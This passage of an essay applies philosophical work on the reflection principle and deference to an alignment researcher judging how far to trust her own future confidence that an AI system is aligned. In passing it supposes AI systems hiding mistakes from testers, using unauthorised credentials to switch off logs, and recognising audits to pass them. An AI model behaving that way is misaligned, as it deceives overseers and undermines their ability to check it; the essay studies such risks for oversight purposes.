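This excess proves nothing on its own, because movement and reduction are equal only on average. If she had dropped to zero instead, the movement would have been 0.16 and the reduction 0.24, a shortfall of 0.08. A coherent person who will end up in one of those two places has a 42% chance of the excess and a 58% chance of the shortfall, so the two cancel out on average. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest test would need a total movement of 4.8 from a start of 0.4, almost 16 times hers, to reject coherence at the usual 5% level from one person's record, whatever evidence she had seen.

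Many such moves would be stronger evidence of incoherence. If people hold 100 unrelated claims at 0.4, and 80 of them rise to 0.95 while 20 fall to zero, as the researcher's forecast would suggest, total movement is 27.4 and the total reduction in uncertainty is 20.2. Coherent people would almost never produce movement that exceeds the reduction by 36%. The claims have to be unrelated because a hundred researchers who all become confident in one system after reading the same report provide little more evidence than one of them.

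The test also detects people who keep changing their minds. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific. Someone who swings from 0.4 to 0.6 and back five times has a movement of 0.4 and no reduction in uncertainty. By the limit on growth, each swing has a probability of at most two thirds, so all ten have a probability below 2%. Grace suggested a sympathetic explanation to Carlsmith, that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that part varies from day to day.

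Real forecasters do revise their forecasts too much. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical questions from 2011 to 2014, Augenblick and Rabin found that the forecasts of more than 3,000 people moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and that people who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once they removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, add that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who spends two years seeing small encouraging signs may therefore become too optimistic.

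But the test is poorly suited to the researcher's worry. It detects drift back towards 0.5 but can miss drift towards "aligned". People who move from 0.6 to 0.95 show a shortfall of 0.07, which would partly cancel the excess of those who start at 0.4. Any move that starts at exactly 0.5 scores zero. Comparing people's average credence at the start with their average at the end is a better way to find drift in one direction.

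### Whether AI forecasts have drifted one way

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026.

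Some forecasts instead overestimated the speed of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. He also reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

Forecasting errors also vary by question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected powerful AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a test of software repairs and underestimated it on a test of hacking. They expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important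 problem.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that scores its writer's ten predictions, found that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of schedule, while no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. The writer decided not to mechanically raise the probability of more extreme events, and noted that tasks chosen for being easy to specify are also easier for AI.

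Most forecasters have had to revise in the same direction, but this doesn't show that they were incoherent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. Someone who gave the two trends equal odds should have done roughly the same. Whichever trend continued, nearly all of those forecasts would miss on the same side. Because these dozens of misses share one cause, they are closer to a single move from 0.4 to 0.95 than to a hundred unrelated moves. Todd also made a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. He had corrected for both problems by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Forecasters who know this record and still underestimate progress for several more years would be much harder to excuse.

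The researcher can use the record now by expecting capable systems somewhat earlier than most people around her do, but it gives her no clear reason to change her credence in A. The forecasts were about what AI can do and how widely people use it. Faster progress could help alignment research or leave less time to check a more capable system. Todd also learned from new benchmark results within months that he had underestimated the pace of progress, but no published score will show the researcher if her confidence in A drifts too high.

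## Memory loss and corrupted judgement

The researcher can't use a published score to tell whether her confidence in A has drifted, so she has to look at what might change it. Her numbers imply that she already distrusts her later judgement, because on the assumption that she will later be 0.95 confident in A, she is now at most 0.5 confident in it. Philosophers have collected cases in which such distrust is reasonable. A later self may have lost information, reason badly, or count things as evidence that her earlier self would have dismissed. Some of these changes need no correction, and the rest need different ones.

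### Losing information

In William Talbott's 1991 example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner, but you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You can predict that your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1. Under Reflection, you should adopt that credence now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

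Van Fraassen answered that a year from now you should have a definite opinion about how often you were eating the dish, but a completely vague one about any particular day, rather than the 0.1. A completely vague opinion rules nothing out, so it can't conflict with what you think tonight. This saves the principle, but it requires people to withhold a number that their own records support. It also won't help the researcher, who will have to decide in two years whether to sign a contract.

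Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, repairs the principle instead. He separates two things for which people rely on a weather forecaster: her information, and her judgement in forming opinions from it. Suppose you trust her judgement completely, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. She doesn't know this and gives rain a 5% chance. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, but you shouldn't ignore her either. You should adopt the credence she has in rain on the supposition that someone has been seeding the clouds. Elga calls an adviser you treat in this way a guru. The same rule applies to your later self:

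Cr0(A | your later credences are Cr1) = Cr1(A | X)

Here X is whatever you know now but won't know later. Your later self doubts that you had spaghetti, but supposing you saw and tasted it, she is sure you did, so you can remain sure tonight.

Other philosophers had proposed that reflection should not apply when people expect to lose information. Elga thinks this goes too far, because someone who has forgotten one thing may have learned much else, so her opinion should still count.

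The researcher can use the rule to calculate how much forgetting matters. Suppose she knows today that an early version of the system hid a mistake from its testers, and she expects nobody to remember this in two years. Suppose also that, given everything else she will know by then, such an incident is eight times as likely for a system that ends up misaligned as for one that ends up aligned. A credence of 0.95 that the system is aligned is odds of 19 to 1. Taking the incident into account cuts the odds to 19 to 8, a credence of about 0.70. Forgetting alone could explain a difference between 0.95 and 0.5 only if the lost information favoured misalignment by 19 to 1. If she knows nothing that damning today, forgetting can't fully explain her distrust.

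People can also lose track of the time. Elga imagines someone waiting for a train without a watch. She gives it a 50% chance of ever coming, and is sure that if it comes, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes no train has come, and she isn't sure whether the hour is over. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is, her credence that the train will come drops to 40%, although nothing has happened that she didn't expect. Elga's correction is to use her future credence conditional on exactly 55 minutes having passed, which is still 50%. Laboratory staff can make the same mistake about warning signs. If trouble would appear only after a system has worked unsupervised for several months, two years without trouble is reassuring only if they remember how much of that time was unsupervised.

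### The road to Shangri-La

In a story by Frank Arntzenius, you may enter Shangri-La only if you will no longer know, once inside, which path you took. The guardians toss a fair coin to choose your path. If it lands heads, you travel by the mountains and keep your memories. If it lands tails, you travel by the sea, and at the gate the guardians replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains.

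The coin lands heads, so you take the mountain path. On the way you are certain of your route, but you know that this certainty will not last. Once inside, you will remember the whole walk, but you will also know that you would have the same memories if you had come by sea. Your credence in "I came by the mountains" will therefore fall to 0.5, even though you will have forgotten nothing.

Briggs treats this as another version of the spaghetti case, and Elga's rule gives the right answer while you are on the path, because your later self, supposing X (that you were walking in the mountains), is certain that you came that way. But here X already contains the answer, so the rule just returns your present opinion, and your later self adds nothing to it.

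What you should believe after you arrive is more controversial. *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, a talk on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog, uses the story to examine whether your beliefs should fit only your current evidence or also your past evidence. In a later post, *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz supposes that while on the mountain path you can choose how your beliefs will change at the gate, and that you want them to be as accurate as possible. He concludes that you should plan to stay confident that you came by the mountains.

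That is right for someone on the mountain path, but the best plan depends on when she makes it. The table measures inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the truth. It assumes that travellers from both paths follow the same plan, since they can't tell which path they took.

| Credence in "mountains" after arrival | Expected inaccuracy, choosing on the mountain path | Expected inaccuracy, choosing before the toss |
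|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone writing general rules for memories like these is in the same position as the person choosing before the toss, and so is a laboratory deciding how far to trust old test reports. If a report would look the same whether the testers ran the audit once or repeated it until the system passed, later readers have to discount it, even when the testers were honest. More detail in the report wouldn't help, just as more vivid memories wouldn't help the traveller. She needs evidence she could only have got on the mountain path, such as a stamped ticket. The laboratory similarly needs something like a log that its testers cannot edit.

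### How organisations forget

Most forgetting is less dramatic and often harmless. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, points out that people don't store their evidence separately from their beliefs. He believes that India has more people than the United States, but can't remember whether he learned it from his mother, a newspaper or school. His belief is now the only record of that evidence, and he has good reason to keep believing it because he usually forms such beliefs reliably.

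Organisations also lose knowledge when the people who hold it leave. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for nuclear warheads no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had left. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers who rebuilt the process found that it had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even complete notes might have left it out.

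An organization can lose track of a warning even while the person who gave it still works there. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had foreseen one of the central mistakes. After operators at another plant wrongly cut back the emergency cooling during an earlier incident, the engineer wrote that the same error could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. Thirteen months later the company had sent none, and the operators at Three Mile Island made the same error.

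Staff turnover at AI laboratories is high enough for this to happen. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and disbanded it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. Nobody has shown that a particular warning was lost as a result, but final papers tend to omit a team's doubts about a method. Of the ways the researcher's later confidence could go wrong, this is the easiest to prevent, because she can write down today what she knows against A, how strongly she thinks it counts and what would answer it.

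### Damaged judgement

A written record won't help you much if your judgement is too impaired to read it well. Maher's driver is sure today that ten drinks would make her wrongly confident that she could drive safely. If she knows that she will have ten drinks tonight, reflection requires her to be certain now that she will be able to drive safely then. Maher adds that we can't defend the principle by saying that rational people don't drink so much, because the drinking may be involuntary. Elga's rule doesn't help either, because the driver has forgotten nothing, so giving her back all her present information would leave her just as confident.

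Briggs explains that the drug LSQ, which makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly, could work in two ways. It might make people draw a conclusion that their evidence doesn't support, or it might give them false beliefs that would reasonably support the conclusion, such as that they just heard God announce that they can fly. People looking for bad reasoning would miss the second. An alignment team could likewise become overconfident by giving favorable test results too much weight, or by reasoning correctly from results that somebody had already filtered.

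If LSQ produces the same confidence whatever the facts are, then learning that you will have that confidence gives you no evidence about those facts, and you should keep your current credence. If the researcher is certain to reach 0.95 in this way, her credence in A conditional on reaching it is her present 0.4.

Maher uses a bet on a fair coin to show how odd it would be to defer anyway. You may call heads or tails, and you win $1 if you are right and lose $2 if you are wrong. The bet is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50, so you decline. Now suppose that a free and harmless drug will make you certain how the coin will land, but you don't know which outcome it will make you certain of. After taking it you will gladly bet. If you satisfy reflection, you are sure now that you will win, so you should take the drug to earn the dollar. In fact you would be calling the toss at random and losing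 50 cents on average.

The same reasoning would corrupt a laboratory's choice of safety work. Suppose a long outside audit and a week of internal presentations would each leave everyone feeling sure about the system, one way or the other. A manager who trusted future confidence regardless of its source would choose the presentations because they cost less.

### Ulysses and Rational Joe

Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will change his mind, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. On van Fraassen's reading, Ulysses expects both his desires and his beliefs to change. He now believes that steering for the rocks would be a disaster, but expects that while he listens he will believe it would bring peace and happiness. Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting the reflection principle to changes that the person herself regards as reasonable, which would exempt cases like this. Van Fraassen preferred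 to leave the principle unchanged and to insist that people who can still manage their opinions should resolve to do so.

To show that managing them is realistic, he describes people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains. If the chilblains get worse, these people start predicting rain only when the pain is stronger than before. They may do this without calculating anything, and they don't treat every first inclination to expect rain as their considered opinion.

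The researcher could try to adjust as chilblain sufferers do. If she expects to feel more at ease with the system each month, she can resolve to demand more reassurance before she counts it as evidence. But chilblain sufferers can adjust because they find out whether it rains. She may never find out whether the systems that reassured her were aligned, so she could correct too little or too much without knowing which. The drinker has a further problem, because alcohol impairs the judgement she would need to notice that she is drunk.

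Green and Hitchcock's Rational Joe expects his errors to balance, and he has no such troubles because he corrects each error as soon as he notices it. Briggs compares ordinary people who copy Joe's trust in himself to people who copy the angels' policy of never apologising, which suits angels because they have nothing to apologise for.

Joe's overestimates and underestimates also have to cancel at each credence he might end up with, such as 0.95 or 0.3, and not just on average across all of them. That is hard to expect, because errors affect which credence a person ends up with. Briggs notes that a later credence of 0.45 in some hard-to-verify hypothesis may well come from sound reasoning, whereas complete certainty is more likely to come from a mistake. Even a researcher with no general bias towards optimism therefore has reason to be suspicious of a later credence of 0.95.

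Errors can also cancel for someone who expects to judge very badly but has no idea in which direction. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence, since she satisfies reflection with no confidence in her later judgement. People who work on alignment usually have some idea which way they are likely to err. Habit, money and the approval of colleagues mostly push someone inside a laboratory towards thinking that its system is safe.

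### Getting used to anomalies

The best-documented case of habituation in engineering is the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of the launch decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

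The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. Engineers found the first damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate it, and kept flying. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed that too and widened what they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She argues that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before, contrary to the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to launch still mattered, but everyone had come to regard it as normal.

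On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, recommended against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The discussion of temperature had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights alone showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission on the accident looked at every flight and found damage on only three of the 20 with O-rings at 66°F or warmer, but on all four at 63°F or colder.

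Someone who joined the shuttle programme in 1985 would have learned that O-ring damage was a known and accepted problem, though the same facts would have alarmed someone from 1980. The later opinion had the added evidence of 24 flights on which the boosters had not destroyed the shuttle, but that was weak evidence of safety. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of getting through all 24.

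The researcher's laboratory could follow the same path without anyone behaving badly. During a test, a model uses a password that nobody gave it. The team investigates, finds that no harm resulted, and adds "may use available credentials" to its list of known behaviours. Six months later a model uses a password to switch off a log, and people compare this with the known behaviour rather than with what they expected before the first incident. In two years the researcher may be at 0.95 partly because incidents that would once have worried her have become routine. To detect this, she needs a description of what would alarm her, written before the first incident, because her sense of what is alarming will have changed.

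### Money and silence

Financial stakes can change how people read evidence even when they try to be fair. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they bargained over a settlement for real money. When they learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The stakes and the file were the same in both groups, so the difference came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind.

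An employee who owns shares in an AI company always reads the evidence about its systems in the first condition. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the related complaint that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements keep staff from raising concerns in public. The month before, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it dropped the terms.

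Discouraging dissent distorts the judgement even of people who have no bias of their own, because they read their colleagues' silence as agreement. Suppose a laboratory dismisses a safety team member who criticised the plan for the handover. The laboratory says he mishandled confidential information, but he says it punished him for speaking out.

His colleagues may have no way to find out who is right, but whether they speak as freely as before may depend on what they believe happened. If they think the laboratory punished him for raising concerns, they may keep quiet even if its account is correct.

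Suppose that where people speak freely, somebody on the researcher's team would object to the handover with probability 0.8 if the system were misaligned, and with probability 0.2 if it were aligned. If nobody objects, her credence in A should rise from 0.4 to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. Now suppose that fear suppresses three out of four objections, so the probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.05. Silence should then raise her credence only to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.48), or about 0.44. If she doesn't know about the fear, she will still raise it to 0.73. She will also encounter silence more often, 86% of the time instead of 44%, so the fear makes misplaced confidence both larger and more common.

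### Changed standards

Some changes are harder to classify as damage. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to take a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists, who think that people may to some extent choose what to believe. The agnostic is 90% confident that if she enrols, the environment will make her a theist. Under Reflection, her current credence in God's existence, on the supposition that it will later be 0.9, should be 0.9. Yet enrolling seems to give her no evidence about whether God exists.

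Briggs thinks the right answer depends on what the student expects the university to do to her. If she expects it to ruin her standards, the case is like LSQ and she need not defer to her later opinion. If she expects it to teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, perhaps in her own feelings, then she should defer, because her later self will be better informed. Briggs adds that this second reading holds only if the education does not lead her to reject conditionalization, since the argument for deferring depends on it.

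She may also expect the university to teach her to see real evidence but overvalue it slightly, or she may not know whether it will improve her standards or ruin them. Suppose her credence in theism is now 0.5, and she thinks that if it rises to 0.9, good and bad teaching are equally likely to be the cause. She should defer fully to the 0.9 if it came from good teaching and not at all if it came from bad teaching. Her current credence in theism, conditional on later reaching 0.9, should therefore be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

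Alignment researchers change their standards of evidence when they change jobs. Someone who has only tested models' behaviour may join a team that studies their internals, and learn to treat certain patterns of activity as signs of deception. She may also pick up the team's habit of assuming that whoever discovered a pattern interpreted it correctly. Before she joins, both changes would look like accepting evidence she can't yet interpret.

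*P and i will believe that not-p* (Bovens 1995) describes a scientist who expects to doubt her discovery within three months, as most scientists in her position rightly do. Briggs adapts the case and at first advises her to stand by her hypothesis for now. After working out when reflection holds, Briggs instead accepts that she should defer to her later doubts now, if the evidence she expects will be true and not misleading and she will respond to it properly.

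The second verdict is better. Suppose nine in ten such discoveries fail, and scientists end up with a credence of 0.01 in those that fail and 0.95 in those that hold up. If a scientist has no special reason to think hers is an exception, her credence should be about 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95, or roughly 0.10, however strong her data look by themselves. Briggs allows that she may have practical reasons to act more confident, since science may benefit when people pursue ideas that will probably fail.

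Both the scientist and the student can predict that they will change their minds, and neither has yet seen anything that would change them. But the scientist expects her doubts to come from experiments that would have turned out differently if her hypothesis were true. A researcher with a new method for detecting deceptive models may be in the scientist's position. If most such methods have failed once other groups tried to defeat them, she should already have much of the doubt those groups will probably give her.

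### Telling learning from corruption in advance

Elga has no general answer to how far to trust an adviser's judgement. He thinks this question is as broad as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis, and that it has to be settled field by field. But the cases rule out some tempting shortcuts.

To decide whether to defer to a future belief, the researcher needs to know whether it will depend on the facts, not just what kind of thing will cause it. Maher returns to the drug that makes people certain how a coin will land, and adds a benevolent genie who will make the coin match whatever the drug makes them believe. Taking the drug is then a good way to find out how the coin will land. Conversely, testimony can be a bad way to learn something if the speaker is merely eloquent. So the researcher shouldn't dismiss her future confidence simply because colleagues will have influenced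 it, since their agreement is evidence that a system is aligned if they would have objected to a misaligned one.

She also can't reject a later view merely because it conflicts with her present one. The philosopher Richard Foley argued that she could. On his account, people have some reason to trust a future opinion because their own present faculties will produce it, but they lose that reason if the opinion conflicts with what they now think. Christensen objects that if the trust rests on one's general reliability, it should extend equally to one's present and future selves. In his thought experiment, a device finds a claim about fish on which you and another person disagree, and replaces your belief with theirs. Using it makes sense if the other person knows more about fish than you do, but not if they know less. If they know exactly as much, it makes no difference whether you use it, and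 the fact that the old belief was yours is no reason to keep it.

Disagreement can still be a warning when the later opinion is absurd. Elga would follow his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Confidence that one can fly by flapping one's arms is similarly absurd, but confidence that an AI system is well aligned is not, at least for someone who already gives it a 40% chance. The researcher therefore can't tell from the 0.95 alone that something has gone wrong.

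The researcher can learn more by testing her judgement on questions with known answers. A driver who doubts her own sobriety can use a breathalyser, which doesn't depend on how sober she feels. Similarly, every few months the researcher could ask colleagues to give her a mixture of ordinary models and models they have trained to misbehave, without telling her which are which. If she becomes more confident about all of them, she is probably getting used to AI systems, but if she becomes more confident only about the ordinary ones, she is learning to tell them apart. It would also help to have people with no shares in the company judge the same models, and to collect everyone's opinions before they hear one another's.

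Such a test is best at detecting habituation and changed standards, because both should affect her view of the practice models as much as her view of the real one. It is worse at detecting the effects of money and fear, since nobody's shares or job depend on what she says about a practice model. And a system that became misaligned in ordinary training might hide it better than the practice models her colleagues made, so a good score would be weaker evidence that she can judge claim A.

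## How much weight a doubtful future view deserves

Tests like these would probably show that the researcher's judgement is fairly good but not perfect. She then has to decide how much weight to give a later 0.95 that she only partly trusts.

Briggs begins with Qualified Reflection, under which a person should follow the reflection principle if she is certain that she will update rationally and that her evidence will be true. The researcher in the outside review example needed the same two certainties. But Qualified Reflection doesn't apply to anyone who is even slightly less than certain of either. Someone who sees a one-in-a-million chance of misreading a result gets no more guidance from it than someone who is sure to take LSQ, the drug that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly.

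Distorted Reflection covers everyone else:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D

D is the expected departure, which is how far she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence would then support. To work it out, she lists the bodies of evidence she might have when her credence is r. For each one, she subtracts the credence it would support from r. She then averages the differences, weighted by how likely each body of evidence is if she is at r:

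D = the sum, over every body of evidence B, of [r − Cr0(A | B and Cr1(A) = r)] × Cr0(B | Cr1(A) = r)

D is positive if she expects to be overconfident and negative if she expects to be underconfident. It can differ for each r, so she may distrust a later credence of 0.95 but trust one of 0.3. Her D at 0.95 is at least 0.45 because, given her present numbers, her credence in A conditional on later reaching 0.95 can be at most 0.5.

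### The drug again, with numbers

In one version of the LSQ case, your confidence that you can fly could be justified only if God told you so. You give this a chance of one in 1,000. If it happens, your evidence will support a confidence of 0.99, and otherwise it will support 0.001. If you take LSQ, you will believe that God has spoken whether or not it is true. So if your confidence is 0.99, either God spoke and your confidence is right, or the drug misled you and you are overconfident by 0.989. D is therefore 0.989 times the chance, given that your confidence is 0.99, that the drug misled you.

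Briggs leaves open how likely you are to take the drug. Here are the results for several values:

| Chance that you take LSQ | D | Credence that you can fly, supposing you will be at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.002 |

In the last row, you keep your present credence. But even a 1% chance of taking the drug removes most of the weight from your later confidence, because the honest route to 0.99 is ten times less likely than the drug. The same 1% would hardly matter if the honest route were common. If the researcher gave herself a 30% chance of reaching 0.95 through sound tests and a separate 1% chance of reaching it through a drug, her D would be only about 0.02.

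### Errors that cancel

D is also zero for someone who judges badly but errs equally in both directions. If the researcher expects her future view to be 0.6 when her evidence supports either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, she can use the 0.6 without adjusting it. But a second opinion on the evidence would be worth much more to her than if she judged well.

When she is nearly certain, errors are much less likely to cancel out. At a credence of 0.95, she can be underconfident by at most 0.05 but overconfident by as much as 0.95. If there is a 10% chance that her evidence supports only 0.5, that possibility adds 0.045 to D. To cancel it, the evidence would have to justify complete certainty in all the remaining cases.

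### Whether the formula gives any advice

Distorted Reflection is true by arithmetic. In the proof, D equals r minus the researcher's credence in A on the supposition that she will be at r, so subtracting D from r just returns that credence. She calculated her D of at least 0.45 from her 0.4 credence in A and her 80% forecast, so she can't use it to check them.

Briggs replies that the formula is useful in the way Bayes's theorem is, because it expresses something hard to calculate in terms of easier parts. That seems right, provided the person using it estimates the parts separately. Suppose she asks what evidence she would have if her credence in A were 0.95. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it would include work on the model's internals that supports 0.95. Otherwise it would consist only of repeated passes on an audit that the system could recognise, which would support 0.57. D is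 then 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.57), or about 0.27, and her credence in A, supposing she reaches 0.95, should be about 0.68.

Her other numbers imply a value of at most 0.5, so she has found a conflict she couldn't see before. She can raise her present credence to at least 0.55, cut her 80% forecast to 58% or less, or decide that she overrated the evidence, but the formula doesn't determine which of these she should do.

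She also took a shortcut by considering only what the evidence supports. This works if having a credence of 0.95 gives her no further information about A, which Briggs thinks is typical, but it fails if misaligned systems are better at making people confident.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Calculating D requires her to know what each body of evidence supports. People are often unsure of this, and her later self may be too. That later self may be at 0.95 and still wonder whether her evidence supports that number.

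Dorst, in *Evidence*, argues that anyone who takes disagreement seriously must be unsure whether they have judged their own evidence correctly. Suppose you look at pictures of two spoons and are 0.7 confident that the top one is longer. A colleague with the same evidence is less confident. If you were certain that 0.7 was the right response, you would conclude that she had misjudged the evidence and ignore her opinion. You can learn from her only if you think you might have misjudged it yourself.

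The reflection principle fails for an expert who is unsure who the expert is. In Dorst's example, the expert is either you or Imani. Imani is certain that she is the expert, while you think it is equally likely to be either of you. Suppose you learn that the expert is 0.5 confident that Imani is the expert. Reflection requires you to be 0.5 confident too. But Imani is certain, so the expert must be you, and your credence that it is Imani should be zero. You can now infer who the expert is, which the expert didn't know when forming that opinion.

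A common repair is to adopt the credence that the expert would have after learning this extra fact. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this repair is too weak. Imagine an expert whose credence that a system is aligned is 0.2 if it is aligned and 0.8 if it isn't. Your own credence is 0.5. If you learn that her credence is 0.2, you should become certain that the system is aligned, and so would she if she learned that the expert's credence was 0.2. You therefore satisfy the repaired principle, even though she leans the wrong way every time and would lose every even-money bet you let her make.

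### Letting an overconfident adviser decide

Dorst and colleagues propose to define deference through decisions. You totally trust an adviser if, for every decision, you would prefer to use her credences and not your own, while keeping your own goals. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates. Write E0(X) for your estimate of some quantity X, such as a payoff, and E1(X) for hers. For every quantity X and every threshold t:

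E0(X | E1(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you suppose that her estimate is at least t, yours is at least t as well. For example, if you suppose she is at least 0.7 confident in a single claim, you should be at least 0.7 confident in it too.

The words "at least" solve the problem with Imani. Both candidates are at least 0.5 confident that she is the expert, so learning that the expert is at least 0.5 confident of this tells you nothing new. Your own confidence stays at 0.5, which satisfies the condition.

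An adviser can deserve total trust even if she doubts herself. Suppose her credence in A is 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if it is false, while yours is 0.5. She is always closer to the truth than you are, so you should let her decide. But if you learned that her credence was 0.9, you should become certain of A rather than adopt her credence, because she is at 0.9 only when A is true.

Dorst and colleagues also work out which self-doubting advisers qualify. Each opinion she might have must be a weighted average of what she would think without her self-doubt and the other opinions she thinks might be the expert's. Your own opinion must be a weighted average of all the opinions she might have. Her 0.9 passes because it is seven-eighths of 1, her opinion without self-doubt, plus one-eighth of 0.2. The adviser who leans the wrong way fails because her 0.2 would become 1 without self-doubt and the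 other possible opinion is 0.8, and no average of 1 and 0.8 is as low as 0.2.

You may also let someone decide whose credences you think are too high. This example uses numbers from the same paper. You are at 0.5, and you expect the following of an adviser who has no doubts about her own expertise:

| Adviser's credence in A | Chance that she has it | Your credence in A, supposing she has it |
|---|---|---|
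| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

You think the adviser is overconfident when her credence is 0.6. Suppose signing a contract scores +9 if the system is aligned and −11 if it isn't, so signing is worthwhile above a credence of 0.55. On your own, you would decline and score 0. The adviser would sign at credences of 1 and 0.6, for an expected score of 0.25 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.75. Letting her decide is therefore better than deciding alone, even though you think she would be wrong to sign at 0.6. Asking for her credence and deciding for yourself would be better still, because you would sign only when she is certain the system is aligned, for an expected score of 2.25.

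For Dorst and colleagues, total trust is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure, meaning every measure on which people always expect their own estimates to score best. One such measure is squared distance from the truth, which in the example has an expected value of 0.13 for her and 0.25 for you. That alone isn't enough for total trust, since you can expect someone to do better on squared distance and still have reason to keep some decisions for yourself.

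You can trust an adviser on some questions and not on others, as people trust a weather forecaster about rain but not about food. The link between trust and accuracy also holds for single questions. For decisions, the paper proves the full equivalence between trusting an adviser and letting her decide for you only when the trust covers every question. It leaves open whether trusting her on one question always means you should let her make the decisions that depend on it.

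You can also trust an adviser about each claim separately and still disagree with her decision when it has several possible outcomes. In one case in the paper, you give three outcomes credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet on them pays 29, −3 and −13 respectively. You value the bet at −0.26, so you would decline it. The adviser would accept it whichever of her possible opinions she held, although you trust her about every claim about the outcomes. A handover contract may be like this, because the loss from it depends on how a system is misaligned as well as on whether it is.

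### What this means for the later 0.95

In the table, the adviser's overconfidence at 0.6 is tolerable because she is right when she is certain. An adviser can't make up for overconfidence at the highest credence she might reach. If the researcher's later credence in A will never exceed 0.95, then supposing it is at least 0.95 is the same as supposing it is exactly 0.95. Total trust requires her current credence in A to be at least 0.95 on that supposition, but it is at most 0.5, so she does not totally trust her later self.

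Her later self may still be of some use. But even in the most favourable case, where she drops to zero whenever she doesn't reach 0.95 and is right to, she expects her later credence to be less accurate than her present one. Its expected squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.24 for her present credence. For the contract in the first section, which scored +10 or −30, letting her later self decide has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30) = −8, so she is better off ruling it out now.

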